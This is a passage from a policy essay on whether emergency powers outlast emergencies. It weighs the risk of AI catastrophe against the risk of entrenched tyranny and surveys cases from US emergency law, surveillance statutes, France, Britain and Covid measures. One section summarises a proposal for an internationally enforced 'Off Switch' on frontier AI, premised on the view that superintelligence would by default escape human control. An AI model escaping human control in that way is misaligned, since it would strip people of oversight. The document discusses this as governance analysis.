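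The answer works better for some measures than for others. It would stop a frightened majority from interning an unpopular minority. It would do little about a system that monitored everyone's use of AI, because such a system burdens all groups alike. The time limit would then be the main safeguard, and Schmidt and Kimbrell have a point when they say that a measure meant to alter society indefinitely is not really temporary. The European example partly supports them. As Chachko and Linos themselves report, Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, proposed in a major 2024 study that the EU make key parts of its stimulus programme permanent. But Draghi's proposal would have to win support in the open, which makes it much better than a decree that nobody ever reviews.

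### What a halt to frontier AI would require

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, propose much stronger control than a licensing system. They work on governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit, and expect that superintelligence built in the near future would by default escape human control and probably cause extinction. They want an internationally enforced halt to frontier AI development until researchers know how to proceed safely, which might take decades or even centuries. Few governments would agree to this now, so for now they ask for an "Off Switch", the laws, institutions and technical tools that would make a halt possible on demand. They expect that a survivable disaster might create the political will to use it.

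Computer chips are the easiest to monitor, because training frontier models takes large numbers of specialized chips and only a few companies make them. States would need to know where the chips were and what people were using them for. Barnett and Scher suggest physical inspections, measurements of power use, tracking devices on the chips and software that classifies the work a data centre is doing. States would also have to watch chip factories for secret production, and might have to check whether anyone was repurposing gaming hardware. The halt might cover running existing models as well as training new ones.

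Controlling chips might not be enough, because dangerous work needs less computing power as researchers find more efficient methods. The amount of hardware under surveillance might have to grow every year. Governments might therefore restrict the publication of some research and guard it against theft, as they do with weapons secrets. Barnett and Scher also ask how to ensure that human experts are not working on dangerous AI, and give "privacy preserving monitoring" of them as an example. They prefer the least invasive methods that would work, partly because worries about authoritarianism would otherwise make the plan unpopular.

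They take the danger of abuse seriously but don't claim to have solved it. They say careful design and joint enforcement by many states would reduce it, and that a treaty with the same obligations for everyone would be much safer than a halt imposed by one country that had won the race to superintelligence. They rate the risk of a bad lock-in as "mid" for their own plan, the same as for the present light regulation, and "high" for an American government project to dominate AI. These ratings are their own judgements on a three-point scale, so two plans with the same rating could differ greatly in risk. They later write that long-term central control of computing "poses a major risk of authoritarian control", and they list how to avoid this among their open questions.

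They also ask what would make a halt more durable than the nuclear agreement with Iran, which the United States left after a change of president. A halt has to survive changes of government, but anyone worried about entrenchment wants emergency powers that the next government can easily repeal. A halt might fail to prevent extinction if voters could end it at the next election, but taking that power away from them would give it some of the qualities of a lock-in, however good its purpose.

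### The trade-off as an inequality

All these authors accept that strong control carries some risk of tyranny. Their claim is that the risk can be worth taking, which is true when:

(catastrophe risk without control − catastrophe risk with control) × loss from catastrophe > added risk of permanent tyranny × loss from permanent tyranny

Suppose that strong central control would cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 2%, and that permanent tyranny would be as bad as the catastrophe. Control would then be worth it only if it raised the risk of permanent tyranny by less than three percentage points.

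The break-even point depends on how bad each outcome is relative to the other. Someone who thinks permanent tyranny is half as bad as extinction, because people would at least be alive, should accept an added risk of tyranny of up to 6%. Someone who thinks it is twice as bad, because it could mean endless suffering, should accept no more than 1.5%. The kind of catastrophe also matters, because humanity might recover from the devastation that Bostrom defines. Anyone who considered that devastation only a tenth as bad as permanent tyranny would put the break-even point at 0.3%, so an argument for control that depends on the threat of extinction doesn't necessarily apply to a second disaster that humanity could survive.

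In the five-step example, which uses illustrative numbers, powers that a government had already taken would lead to permanent tyranny 0.6% of the time. This is well below the break-even point of 3%, so strong central control would be worth the risk. If the chance of irreversibility were 50% instead of 10%, the risk would rise to 3% and control would only break even. Two people who agree about the danger of AI could therefore disagree about control if one of them thinks that AI would make tyrants very hard to remove.

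Those figures are for a single government. International control complicates the comparison, because a strong global authority would already have worldwide reach, and the loss would be much larger if it became tyrannical. A treaty under which many states check one another would be less dangerous than a world government, but also easier to break.

A policy can pass the test and still do worse than a weaker one. In this table the losses are again equal, so the best policy has the lowest total, if we ignore the small chance that both harms occur.

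| Policy | Risk of catastrophe | Added risk of permanent tyranny | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new control | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Control of a few frontier developers | 3% | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| Control of all computing | 2% | 2% | 4% |

Either kind of control is better than doing nothing, but the narrower kind is best. Extending control to all computing would lower the risk of catastrophe by one more point and raise the risk of tyranny by one and a half. Bostrom's practical advice is consistent with this reasoning. He suggests starting with partial measures, such as closer monitoring of certain biology laboratories, but warns that they protect against only some dangers, and perhaps only for a time.

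### Who would estimate the risks in a crisis

Posner argues that the executive should make the estimates because it is more competent to do so, which makes sense for the left-hand side of the inequality. Security agencies would have the classified evidence and could compel companies to hand over their own. Companies know their own models best, but they might play down the danger to avoid a shutdown, or exaggerate it to have a rival's model shut down.

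The right-hand side is different because it depends on how likely officials or their successors are to abuse the powers they are requesting. Officials have no special expertise on this and an obvious reason to give a low number. Opposition parties, judges and historians of past emergencies are better placed to judge it, though opposition parties have their own reasons to exaggerate. Secrecy makes it harder to divide the judgments this way, since people who cannot see the evidence of danger can't tell whether a given risk of tyranny is worth accepting.

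Even honest experts would disagree widely about the risk from AI. Barnett and Scher observe that the same evidence of AI risk convinces some people but not others. They say that false alarms would be harmful, but that humanity would lose if the world pressed the Off Switch too late. They leave open how to balance these errors. A disaster would settle some of the disagreement about whether AI can do great harm, but it would reveal much less about the chance of extinction, on which the case for permanent control depends.

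Officials can put off some of these estimates. Barnett and Scher divide a halt into an immediate response, a pause of months or years, and a long moratorium. An order to shut down one runaway system for a week adds very little to the risk of permanent tyranny, so an official with only an hour to decide could reasonably consider the danger alone. A moratorium lasting decades could add a great deal to that risk, but a government would have months to decide on it while the pause was in force. The case for deferring to the executive is therefore strong for the shutdown order but weak for the moratorium, because legislators and courts would have had time during the pause to examine the evidence and ask who would control the system after the next election.

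## The case that the danger is overstated

Sceptics accept that governments take new powers in emergencies, but they doubt that these powers accumulate from one crisis to the next or that would-be autocrats have much need of a disaster. Some are lawyers who want judges to defer to the executive, and others are economists who share Higgs's interest in why government grew but explain that growth differently.

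### Powers that lapsed

A historian who traces a government's current powers back to their origins will find many that began in a war or a depression. The powers that governments gave up are easier to miss. Suppose a government takes 100 new powers in a war and drops 90 of them within five years. An accurate book about the other ten could still leave its readers thinking that such powers usually last.

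Examples of governments retreating from emergency measures are easy to find. Crooked Timber (2010), an academic group blog, remarked that the ratchet in counterterrorism law seemed confined to the United States. It cited an Australian bill that year that would remove some of the most objectionable parts of a 2005 anti-terrorism law and repeal the country's sedition laws. Several American states curbed their governors' emergency powers after the Covid-19 pandemic.

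Higgs can answer that he never said every emergency measure stays. In an encyclopedia entry for Econlib, he names New York City's rent control, which dates from the Second World War, as one of the remnants. The Australian bill also fits his theory, since it came five years after the original law and removed only some of it.

Even so, the objection limits what Higgs's cases can prove. They are good evidence that emergency powers can last, but estimating the probability of the persistence step requires knowing how often they do, and the cases are poor evidence of that. Counting powers wouldn't be quite enough either, because a government that gave up ninety minor powers could still be dangerous if it kept one that let it read what citizens ask AI systems.

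### Bigger government without a crisis

Public spending in seventeen rich countries rose from an average of about 13% of GDP in 1913 to nearly 46% in 1996, according to Econlib's *Government Growth*. Crises are only one possible cause. In *The Growth of Government*, Samuels (1993) objected that Higgs's crisis-based explanation rests on a particular ideological view of law and the economy and deals badly with the alternatives.

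The first charge is weak, because a libertarian can be right about why governments grow. The second is harder to answer. Higgs does open his book with a survey of rival hypotheses, and he later argued that gradual changes, such as industrialization and the spread of the vote, shape how a society responds to crises. This is plausible, but it makes the separate contribution of crises very hard to measure.

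The best-known rival explanation is Wagner's Law, which holds that the state's share of the economy rises as people get richer, partly because they want more education and welfare. In *Does Technology Drive the Growth of Government?*, Cowen (2021) offers technology as another partial cause, since large governments need a degree of communication and coordination that became possible only in the late nineteenth century. His explanation is not very reassuring about AI, because if better tools for organizing people allowed governments to grow, AI could do the same without any disaster.

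Much of the argument has been about Sweden. Cowen pointed out that it avoided both world wars and had a relatively mild depression in the 1930s, yet still ended up with one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. This persuaded the economist Bryan Caplan to give up Higgs's theory before he had checked the figures. When he checked them, he reported on Econlib (2014) that neutral Sweden had spent almost as much staying out of the Second World War as other countries spent fighting it. Its government's share of national output rose by 25 percentage points, compared with 35 in the United States.

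So Sweden did have a crisis. Cowen replied in the comments that the figures contradicted Higgs, because the war hadn't moved Swedish spending off its longer-run trend. Caplan answered that the trend had changed in the 1930s, and that Sweden had given up only some of its wartime growth. Another reader wondered how to decide where the trend line should start.

Durevall and Henrekson (2010), in *The Futile Quest for a Grand Explanation of Long-run Government Expenditure*, used much longer records, starting in 1800 for Sweden and 1830 for Britain. In both countries, government spending rose sharply as a share of output in the First World War and did not return to its old level, as a ratchet effect would predict. They found no similar effect in either country after the Second World War once they allowed for the underlying growth in spending. Sweden's share peaked again in the economic crises of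 1982 and 1993, but fell after each.

They also tested a version of the ratchet that works through recessions. If a slump raised the state's share of output by three points and the next boom lowered it by only two, each cycle would leave the share one point higher. Britain did have a lopsided pattern between 1948 and 1984, and they estimate that it accounted for about 70% of the growth in the state's share. But the pattern came from rapid increases in spending during good times, which isn't how the ratchet is supposed to work. They conclude that the ratchet is not a general cause of growth in government spending.

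In the comments on Econlib, Higgs called the exchange about Sweden "grotesquely disconnected" from what he had claimed. He usually replies to such evidence that the scope of government matters more than its spending, and in the case of AI he is right. But without the spending figures, the evidence for the ratchet is mostly case histories, which are open to the objection about selection.

### What would stop the powers from falling?

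In *Accommodating Emergencies*, Posner and Vermeule (2003) argue that there is no mechanism for a ratchet, in which executive power rises in an emergency and then cannot fall. They reason that people who can agree to a restriction can usually also agree to end it. The ratchet theory also assumes that people keep consenting to changes they ought to know will be permanent. Posner and Vermeule think long-term changes in technology and population better explain the rise of executive power. They add that their opponents overlook possible trends in the other direction, such as the rise of individual rights.

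Higgs and his followers name forces that preserve emergency measures, including new agencies and the lobbies that form around them. A sceptic could reply that these forces protect peacetime policies just as well. But an emergency makes it easier to pass a law without making it easier to repeal one afterwards. American emergency law has a similar imbalance. The president can declare an emergency with only his signature. *Back to Good* (Weitzman, 2021) explains that under the National Emergencies Act, as Congress amended it after a 1983 Supreme Court decision, simple majorities in both houses cannot take crisis powers away from a president who objects. He can veto their attempt, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each house.

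Vermeule has also challenged the idea that frightened legislators give the executive a blank cheque. Vermeule (2008), in *Emergency Lawmaking after 9/11 and 7/7*, examines three laws and finds that each gave the executive substantially less than it had requested:

- Three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress authorized military force against those responsible. It rejected White House wording that would have covered any future "terrorism or aggression", and a standing power for the president to spend whatever he thought necessary.
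- The Bush administration wanted to detain foreigners indefinitely on national security grounds without judicial review. The Patriot Act allowed seven days, with review.
- After the London bombings of July 2005, Tony Blair's government tried to raise the limit on holding terrorism suspects from fourteen days to ninety, and lost in the House of Commons.

Legislators can evidently bargain even when they are afraid. But Vermeule accepts that executives usually gain authority in an emergency, and he argues about whether they gain too much, not how long they keep it. One of his own examples supports the ratchet theory, which holds that emergency powers outlast the emergency. House Republicans had insisted on sunset clauses for many of the more controversial parts of the Patriot Act, but when those provisions were due to expire, Congress extended them several times, modified them slightly and made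 most of them permanent.

Replying to the law professor Mark Tushnet, who had stressed the harm that emergencies can do, Posner and Vermeule credited the American Civil War with the emancipation of slaves, the Great Depression with social security, and the First World War with votes for women. All three changes outlasted the emergency, so these examples seem to conflict with their doubts that there is a mechanism that makes emergency changes last. They could say that good changes last because people want to keep them, while bad ones lose support. This may well be true of a pension that voters receive every month, but it would be much less true of a secret system for monitoring AI use, which voters would have little chance to judge.

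### Autocrats who don't wait for a disaster

Elected leaders can weaken democracy without a disaster, and often do so without emergency powers. Hungary's governing party won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010 and passed a new constitution the next year without the opposition's support.

Leaders can also declare an emergency without a disaster. Weitzman describes President Trump's 2019 declaration at the Mexican border as a pretext for funding his wall. Canaparo and Larkin (2023), in *The Constitution and Emergencies*, a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, accuse presidents of both parties of using emergency powers to pursue political agendas they could not otherwise achieve. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law during a dispute with the opposition-controlled legislature, which voted within hours to lift it. In response, Dorf on Law's *The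 Inevitability of Emergency Powers* (2024) discussed whether constitutions should include emergency powers at all.

If would-be autocrats can entrench themselves without a disaster, the five-step product overstates how much a disaster adds to the risk, because some governments that entrenched themselves after one would have done so anyway. Suppose a country's chance of entrenched authoritarian rule over the next twenty years is 4% without an AI disaster and 5% with one. Preventing the disaster would then lower the risk by one percentage point, not five.

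But the gap could be much wider than that. South Korea's legislators might have found it harder to defy the president if an AI-assisted attack had killed thousands of people that week. A disaster might also leave behind tools, such as a remote shutdown system, that a would-be autocrat could not easily have built in calm times. Ambitious leaders exist either way, but a disaster could give them the means and the excuse they might otherwise lack.

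### What Bhopal left behind

Some technological disasters have led to ordinary safety regulation. On December 3, 1984, a chemical factory in Bhopal, India, released gas that killed thousands of people. Chatterje (2013) reports that the disaster alerted the world to the dangers of toxic industrial substances and prompted new legislation in the United States.

The main American law was the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986. It made companies tell local emergency planners which hazardous chemicals they held, and made many of them report their toxic releases every year. The government had to publish those reports, so neighbours and journalists could learn as much from them as officials did. Citizens could also sue companies that failed to report. Roush's doctoral thesis on Bhopal, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, *Catastrophe and Control* (1994), argues that technological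 disasters enhance democracy. The American law supports that view, since it gave the public new ways to watch industry.

India responded by giving the state more power. A 1985 law gave the central government the exclusive right to represent the victims in court, and in 1989 the government settled their claims against Union Carbide, the American company whose subsidiary ran the factory, for $470 million. The Environment (Protection) Act of 1986 let the government close a factory or cut off its electricity and water. This is close to the power a government would want over a data centre after an AI disaster, and India has kept it. Yet the country held a national election in the same month as the disaster, and the winning party lost power at the next election, in 1989. India's experience suggests that a state can keep a shutdown power for decades while voters remain able to remove the government.

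Disasters don't always win votes for stricter rules either. Kahn (2007), in *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?*, studied votes in the US House of Representatives after Bhopal, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the discovery of toxic waste at Love Canal and the Exxon Valdez oil spill. He analysed votes on 380 pieces of environmental legislation from 1973 to 2002, according to *Environmental Disasters Reduce the Likelihood of Pro-Green Votes by Members of Congress* (2007), a news report on the study. On average, representatives were less likely to support the 15 bills that directly followed a disaster. Kahn's explanation is that such bills often go too far for representatives who usually vote for environmental protection. If so, his result doesn't show that disasters lead to weaker regulation, because a sweeping bill that passes with fewer votes can still change more than a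 modest one.

Bhopal is a better guide to an AI accident at one company's site, where the government would know whom to blame, than to a terrorist attack that used AI. After an attack, officials would search for an enemy, and their response would probably resemble the one after September 11.

### The questions that separate the three positions

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how bad permanent tyranny would be compared with extinction. Most of the rest is about five questions of fact.

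1. Do emergency powers persist? Believers in the ratchet expect many of them to last, and sceptics expect most to lapse. Supporters of strong control can agree with the believers and still want the powers. A fair test has to include the powers that governments gave up.
2. Do the powers harm democracy? India kept its shutdown power and went on changing its governments at elections. The hard part is working out whether countries that declare emergencies become less democratic than they would have been anyway.
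3. Who gains control of AI? Most writers on the ratchet expect the state to gain, but after a disaster a government might depend on the few companies that understand the technology. New rules might also protect those companies from competitors.
4. Does AI make that control durable? Earlier autocrats needed soldiers, police and informers, who could refuse orders or change sides. AI might replace some of them, although AI-based repression has weaknesses of its own.
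5. Do limits on the powers hold? If courts, legislatures and expiry dates work under pressure, a government could take strong powers at a lower risk of tyranny. If they usually fail, there is good reason to resist even narrow powers, because a later government could widen them.

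## Do emergency powers outlast the emergency?

After an emergency, a government may keep spending more than it used to, keep the legal powers it took, or keep a surveillance system it built. These outcomes don't always occur together, so whether an emergency seems to have lastingly expanded government can depend on which one is measured. US federal spending rose from about 21% of GDP in 2019 to about 31% in 2020, and was still about 23% in 2024. Over the same years, many state governors lost legal powers they had held long before Covid-19.

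Legal powers are harder to track than budgets because they can continue under another name. A legislature may let an emergency measure expire after copying it into ordinary law, or an agency may find an older statute that serves the same purpose. A power has outlasted the emergency if officials can still do much the same things to much the same people.

### Spending and regulation

Economists test whether crises leave governments larger by comparing many countries. *Crises and government* (2018), a chapter in a book on economic freedom, estimates how the size and scope of government change over five and ten years when countries have crises. Currency crises, in which a country's money suddenly loses much of its value, are associated with growth in the size of government over five years and larger growth over ten.

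This is evidence of lasting growth, but not quite of the ratchet Higgs described, in which the government gives back part of what it gained. If a crisis lifted public spending from 30% of GDP to 36% and the government later gave up half of the increase, the rise would be six points after five years and three after ten. If the rise is instead larger after ten years than after five, government has kept growing, perhaps because the crisis weakened people's faith in markets, as Higgs would expect. But perhaps the countries that have currency crises would have spent more anyway. The chapter also acknowledges that cause and effect are hard to separate because the size of a government is linked to the quality of its institutions.

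Bjørnskov and Rode (2019), in *Crisis, Ideology, and Interventionist Policy Ratchets*, studied growth crises (sharp economic slowdowns) between 1975 and 2015 in the 69 countries where they could measure the government's economic ideology. Crises increased both government size and regulation more when the left was in power. This supports one part of Higgs's argument, that a crisis enlarges government only where leaders already believe in an active state.

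Bjørnskov and Rode also tested whether the growth of the state survived a change of government. If a left-wing cabinet expands the state in a slump and voters then elect the right, much of the expansion should remain under the ratchet theory. They found some evidence of this. Certain crisis policies tended to become permanent whatever the ideology of later governments. Reversal seemed possible, but on average it did not clearly happen.

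Both studies concern economic crises. For wars, Durevall and Henrekson found a lasting rise in Swedish and British government spending after the First World War, but none beyond the existing trend after the Second. Novak (2025), in *Endogenous Ratcheting*, interprets the recent run of crises as a period of government growth rather than austerity, and stresses that institutions influence how much of the growth lasts. Together, these results make it likely that governments often remain somewhat larger after a crisis, but they provide little evidence about authoritarian rule. A permanent bank rescue fund and a permanent power to detain people without trial would both count as persistence, but only the detention power would help a president stay in office.

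### American national emergencies

The United States has tried to stop emergencies from lasting indefinitely. Little writes on History.com that a Senate committee formed in 1973 found four outdated national emergencies still in effect, including the banking emergency Franklin Roosevelt declared in 1933. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* reports that the committee also found more than 470 emergency powers in federal law. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended all four emergencies. Under the act, a new emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and Congress is supposed to consider every six months whether it should continue.

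Presidents routinely renew national emergencies, and Congress has almost never held the six-monthly votes on them. The Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, has 91 entries up to June 2026 in its list *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*. According to the notes on each entry, 47 are clearly in force and the status of several more is unclear. Including those gives a total close to the 54 that the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog reports.

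President Carter declared the oldest US national emergency still in effect on November 14, 1979, ten days after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran. Iran freed the hostages in January 1981. President Trump renewed the emergency on November 3, 2026. The White House's short notice, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026), gives two reasons: relations with Iran have not returned to normal, and the two countries are still carrying out agreements from 1981. Relations were not normal, since the United States and Iran had been at war earlier in 2026, but the crisis that justified the declaration had ended 45 years before.

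The total number of declarations makes American emergency government look worse than it is. Most of them let the president impose sanctions, such as freezing the assets of foreign officials or drug traffickers, under a 1977 law that requires a declared emergency. They have little effect on most Americans. Their persistence shows that a yearly expiry date is a weak limit when one person can renew with a signature, but a long-running sanctions programme against Belarus is a poor model for a power to monitor citizens.

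The emergencies on the list that were declared for domestic disasters ended much sooner. In September 2005, President George W. Bush suspended a federal wage law in areas hit by Hurricane Katrina, and he lifted the suspension after two months. President Obama declared an emergency over swine flu in October 2009, and apparently no one renewed it. The Covid-19 emergency lasted from March 2020 until April 2023, when President Biden signed a congressional resolution ending it. But the emergency that Bush declared three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001 was still in force in June 2026, and presidents had used it to call up reservists and manage military appointments.

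Counting entries can also understate how long emergency powers last, because some emergencies that ended had successors. President Reagan declared one in 1983 to keep export controls in force after Congress let the statute behind them expire. He revoked it two months later and declared another in 1984. Presidents did the same in 1990, twice in 1994, and in 2001, and the 2001 emergency remains in force.

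An emergency declaration may also stay in force after the president loses the power he wanted it for. In April 2025 Trump declared the trade deficit an emergency and imposed tariffs on most of the world. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the law he had relied on did not allow the tariffs, as Diamond recounts. Trump ended those tariffs, but a month later he renewed the emergency for another year.

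### Surveillance law after September 11

Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI ask a secret court to order companies to hand over "any tangible things" relevant to a terrorism investigation. Congress set it to expire at the end of 2005, then extended it repeatedly. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the agency was using it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans in bulk. A federal appeals court held in May 2015 that section 215 had never authorized this. The next month Congress banned bulk collection and renewed the rest of the section.

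The NSA then ran a narrower phone records programme until early 2019. It cost about $100 million, and a federal oversight board found that it had given the FBI new information only twice. Section 215 came up for renewal again in March 2020. Each chamber of Congress passed a bill, but the two never agreed on one version. Trump, angry about the FBI's surveillance of a former campaign adviser, threatened a veto. The power lapsed on March 15, more than eighteen years after Congress created it.

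Even then, investigators could keep using section 215 in cases they had already opened, and the law otherwise went back to a narrower, pre-2001 form. The FBI also kept its national security letters, which demand certain records without a judge's approval. Section 215 can fairly be counted as a power that ended, but it ended late, after a leak, an adverse court ruling and a finding that its main use was nearly worthless.

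Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has been much more durable. It grew out of a secret warrantless wiretapping programme that Bush approved in October 2001. Newspapers exposed the programme in 2005, and Congress authorised much of it by law in 2008. Under section 702, intelligence agencies can make American companies turn over the communications of foreigners abroad. McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, reports that there are hundreds of thousands of targets a year and that, according to the government, more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the material. When a foreign target talks to an American, the agencies also get the American's side of the conversation, and the FBI can search for it without a warrant.

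Congress renewed section 702 in 2012, 2018 and 2024. In April 2026 a bipartisan group held out for a warrant requirement and forced a ten-day extension. *Keep Pushing* (Guariglia, 2026), on the website of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, celebrated that extension. In June a further temporary extension failed, again with opposition from both parties, according to ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026). The law expired on June 12.

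The surveillance continued after the law lapsed because a court approves the programme for a year at a time, and its approval stays valid even if the statute expires. Companies therefore still have to comply. The existing orders run out on March 17, 2027, nine months after the law did (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). McDaniel reports that some lawmakers feared companies would use the lapse to challenge the orders in court, though people on every side of the debate expected such challenges to fail.

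Supporters have used the extra time to try again. In November 2026 the senior Democrats on the House and Senate intelligence committees were pressing for a renewal before the new Congress, with its Democratic majority, took office. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Democratic support had collapsed in the spring, when Trump chose a loyalist with a background in mortgage regulation to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily, but Sledge reports that the collapse was not permanent. Some of the power's defenders evidently set aside their doubts about who would be using it.

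The lapse still matters because supporters of section 702 now have to revive an expired law, not just extend one in force. Senator Ron Wyden, who has fought the law for years, told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform. If Congress does nothing, the agencies will lose the power in March. If it renews the law with a warrant requirement, the power will persist in a weaker form, roughly as Higgs's theory predicts.

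### France after the Paris attacks

On November 13, 2015, terrorists killed 130 people in and around Paris, and President Hollande declared a state of emergency within hours. He used a 1955 law from the war in Algeria, which let officials search homes without a judge's warrant, confine people to a particular place and ban demonstrations. Parliament had to approve any extension beyond twelve days, and the National Assembly approved the first by 551 to 6. Five more extensions followed, one of them after a lorry attack in Nice killed 86 people in July 2016.

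The police carried out more than 4,000 searches under the emergency. Within two weeks of declaring it, the government had also used its powers for something other than fighting terrorism. Police placed 24 environmental activists under house arrest before the Paris climate conference, arguing that protests would distract officers from the terrorist threat.

France's state of emergency ended on November 1, 2017, after almost two years. Two days earlier, President Macron had signed a counterterrorism law that kept weaker versions of four emergency powers. Officials could set up security zones around events, close places of worship that they accused of inciting terrorism, restrict the movements of suspects who had not been convicted of anything, and search homes. A judge now has to approve each search, for instance, and officials can no longer confine suspects to their homes, only to an area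 at least as large as their town. The four provisions were due to expire at the end of 2020, but Parliament extended them and then made them permanent in July 2021.

France is the clearest example of a ratchet among the cases considered here, because the government's powers grew and were then only partly cut back. Tracking only declarations of emergency would miss the powers that remained, since the declared emergency ended in 2017.

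France has ended other emergencies more completely. The government used the same 1955 law during the riots of November 2005 and lifted the emergency after eight weeks, before its legal end date, because the riots had stopped. In March 2020 parliament created a separate health emergency for Covid-19, which it let end in the summer of 2022. The country's institutions were much the same each time, but the threats differed. Riots and infections can visibly subside, whereas no minister can announce that terrorism is over. A minister who gave up the powers a month before an attack would expect to be blamed.

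### Britain's wartime identity cards

The British Parliament introduced identity cards at the start of the Second World War, when the government needed a register of the population for conscription and rationing. The National Registration Act of 1939 was to remain in force until the government declared the emergency over. The war ended in 1945, but the government made no such declaration. By 1950 dozens of government agencies were using the register, and the police regularly asked people for their cards on routine matters.

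In December 1950 a constable stopped a London motorist, Clarence Willcock, and asked for his identity card. Willcock refused to produce it. The High Court upheld his conviction in 1951, but the Lord Chief Justice criticized the police for using a wartime security measure in ordinary policing and said doing so would make the public resent them. A new Conservative government, elected that October on a promise to reduce controls, abolished the cards in February 1952.

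The cards lasted six and a half years beyond the end of the war, although the danger had clearly ended. Rationing, which continued until 1954, gave officials a reason to keep them. After the cards ended, part of the system survived in a harmless form. The new National Health Service had taken over the register to keep track of patients, and many people's identity numbers became their health service numbers. The police, however, lost the power to demand a card. Parliament introduced identity cards again in 2006, but a later government scrapped them in 2010 and destroyed the database.

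### The backlash against American governors

All fifty US state governors used sweeping emergency powers against Covid-19. They closed businesses and schools, limited gatherings and required masks, and they often extended their powers by renewing their own declarations. In Pennsylvania, Governor Tom Wolf's first declaration was for 90 days. *The Lockdown Showdown*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, reports that he had renewed it four times by early 2021. Both houses of the legislature had voted to end it in June 2020, but the state's supreme court ruled that the governor could veto their decision, so they needed two-thirds of each chamber to override him.

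So the legislators proposed a state constitutional amendment, which a governor cannot veto. It limited an emergency declaration to 21 days unless the legislature extended it. Voters approved the amendment in May 2021.

Other states did much the same as Pennsylvania, but by statute. Kentucky capped declarations at 30 days without legislative consent and barred the governor from issuing a "substantially similar" one for 90 days afterwards. Idaho's limit is 60 days and Ohio's is 30. Ohio also prohibited stay-at-home orders. In *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers* (2026), Schwab counts fifteen states that cut governors' powers by law, plus Michigan, where a court did so at the legislature's request. Together these states have about 43% of the American population. Some of the new time limits are as short as ten days, and some laws forbid particular measures, such as closing businesses or restricting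 worship.

The governors' pandemic powers are a strong counterexample to the ratchet, the idea that powers gained in an emergency outlast it. The governors' orders ended, and many governors then had less power than before the crisis. Schwab describes how state executives steadily gained emergency authority over two centuries, and how that trend reversed in about two years.

Partisanship explains part of the reversal. In Pennsylvania and Kentucky, Republican legislators restrained Democratic governors. But Republicans in Idaho and Ohio curbed governors of their own party, and Democrats in New York struck down several of Andrew Cuomo's orders. Connecticut's Democratic legislature voted six times to extend its governor's powers.

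Schwab, a former general counsel of Pennsylvania, thinks the reversal went too far. If tornadoes struck Kentucky and breached a dam, the governor would have thirty days to act. After that, the recovery would depend on a part-time legislature that might be unable or unwilling to meet, and federal aid could stall. He would rather have legislatures meet automatically in an emergency and governors report more fully, while leaving governors able to act. He also objects that giving legislatures more power is less democratic than it looks, because some represent a minority of voters as a result of how their districts are drawn. In 2022, Indiana's supreme court struck down one of the new laws, which would have let legislators call themselves into session during an emergency.

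If Schwab is right, a backlash can leave a state worse prepared for its next disaster. That harm would result from the ratchet failing, so it would not be evidence that the ratchet exists.

But the governors' powers had already lasted a long time by 2020. Idaho's legislature passed its emergency law in the 1960s because it feared a nuclear attack, and the law was still in force almost sixty years later, when a governor used it against COVID-19. Kentucky's law dated from 1998, and governors had mostly used it for storms. A power that hardly anyone notices can survive for decades, and the legislatures acted only after governors had used these powers to close restaurants and churches.

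### Contact tracing

Dozens of governments built phone apps during the pandemic to find people who had been near an infected person. The apps are a useful test of whether a surveillance system stays in use after an emergency, because governments built them quickly and for one purpose, and usually promised to use them for nothing else.

Singapore introduced TraceTogether in March 2020. The app, and later a token that people could carry instead of a phone, recorded which other users had been nearby. Ministers said that officials would use the data only for contact tracing, and by the end of the year nearly four-fifths of residents had joined. In January 2021 a minister told parliament that the police could obtain the data under the ordinary code of criminal procedure, and the police had already tried to use it in a murder investigation.

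After a public outcry, parliament passed a law the next month that let police use the data only to investigate seven categories of serious crime, such as murder, rape and terrorism. Although the law was a restriction, it confirmed a use that the government had said would not happen. The government stopped the programme in February 2023 and said it had deleted the data, except for the records in the murder case.

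Australia's COVIDSafe app, which launched in April 2020, had stronger legal protection from the start. Within weeks parliament made it a crime, with up to five years in prison, to use the data for anything but contact tracing. The police do not appear to have used the data. The app was also nearly useless for contact tracing. By the time the government shut it down in August 2022, it had cost about A$21 million and found only seventeen contacts that human tracers had missed.

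The national law seems to have mattered, because it did not cover Western Australia's own app, SafeWA, and the state's police obtained that app's records for a murder investigation and another violent crime. People had used SafeWA to register their visits to shops and restaurants, and the government had told the public that the records were for contact tracing. After the police access became known in 2021, the state passed its own ban.

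In June 2022, a phone system built to control Covid worked for a few days as a tool against dissent in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou. More than 1,300 people who had lost access to their savings in several rural banks, many of whom were planning to protest, found that their health codes had turned red, whether or not they were infected. The red codes barred them from travelling and from entering public buildings. The authorities punished five local officials, and the national government dropped most uses of the codes that December when it abandoned its "zero Covid" policy.

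None of these systems became permanent in its original form. But officials may misuse a surveillance system well before the emergency ends, as when Singaporean police sought the data during the pandemic. An expiry date would not have prevented that, though a criminal penalty probably did prevent similar misuse in Australia.

### Why some powers ended

The table sets out the main cases.

| Power | Began | What became of it |
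|---|---|---|
| British identity cards | 1939 | Abolished in 1952 |
| US emergency over September 11 | 2001 | Still in force in June 2026 |
| Section 215 | 2001 | Lapsed in 2020 |
| Section 702 | 2008 | Law lapsed in June 2026, but surveillance may continue until March 2027 |
| French state of emergency | 2015 | Ended in 2017, with four powers permanent in milder form since 2021 |
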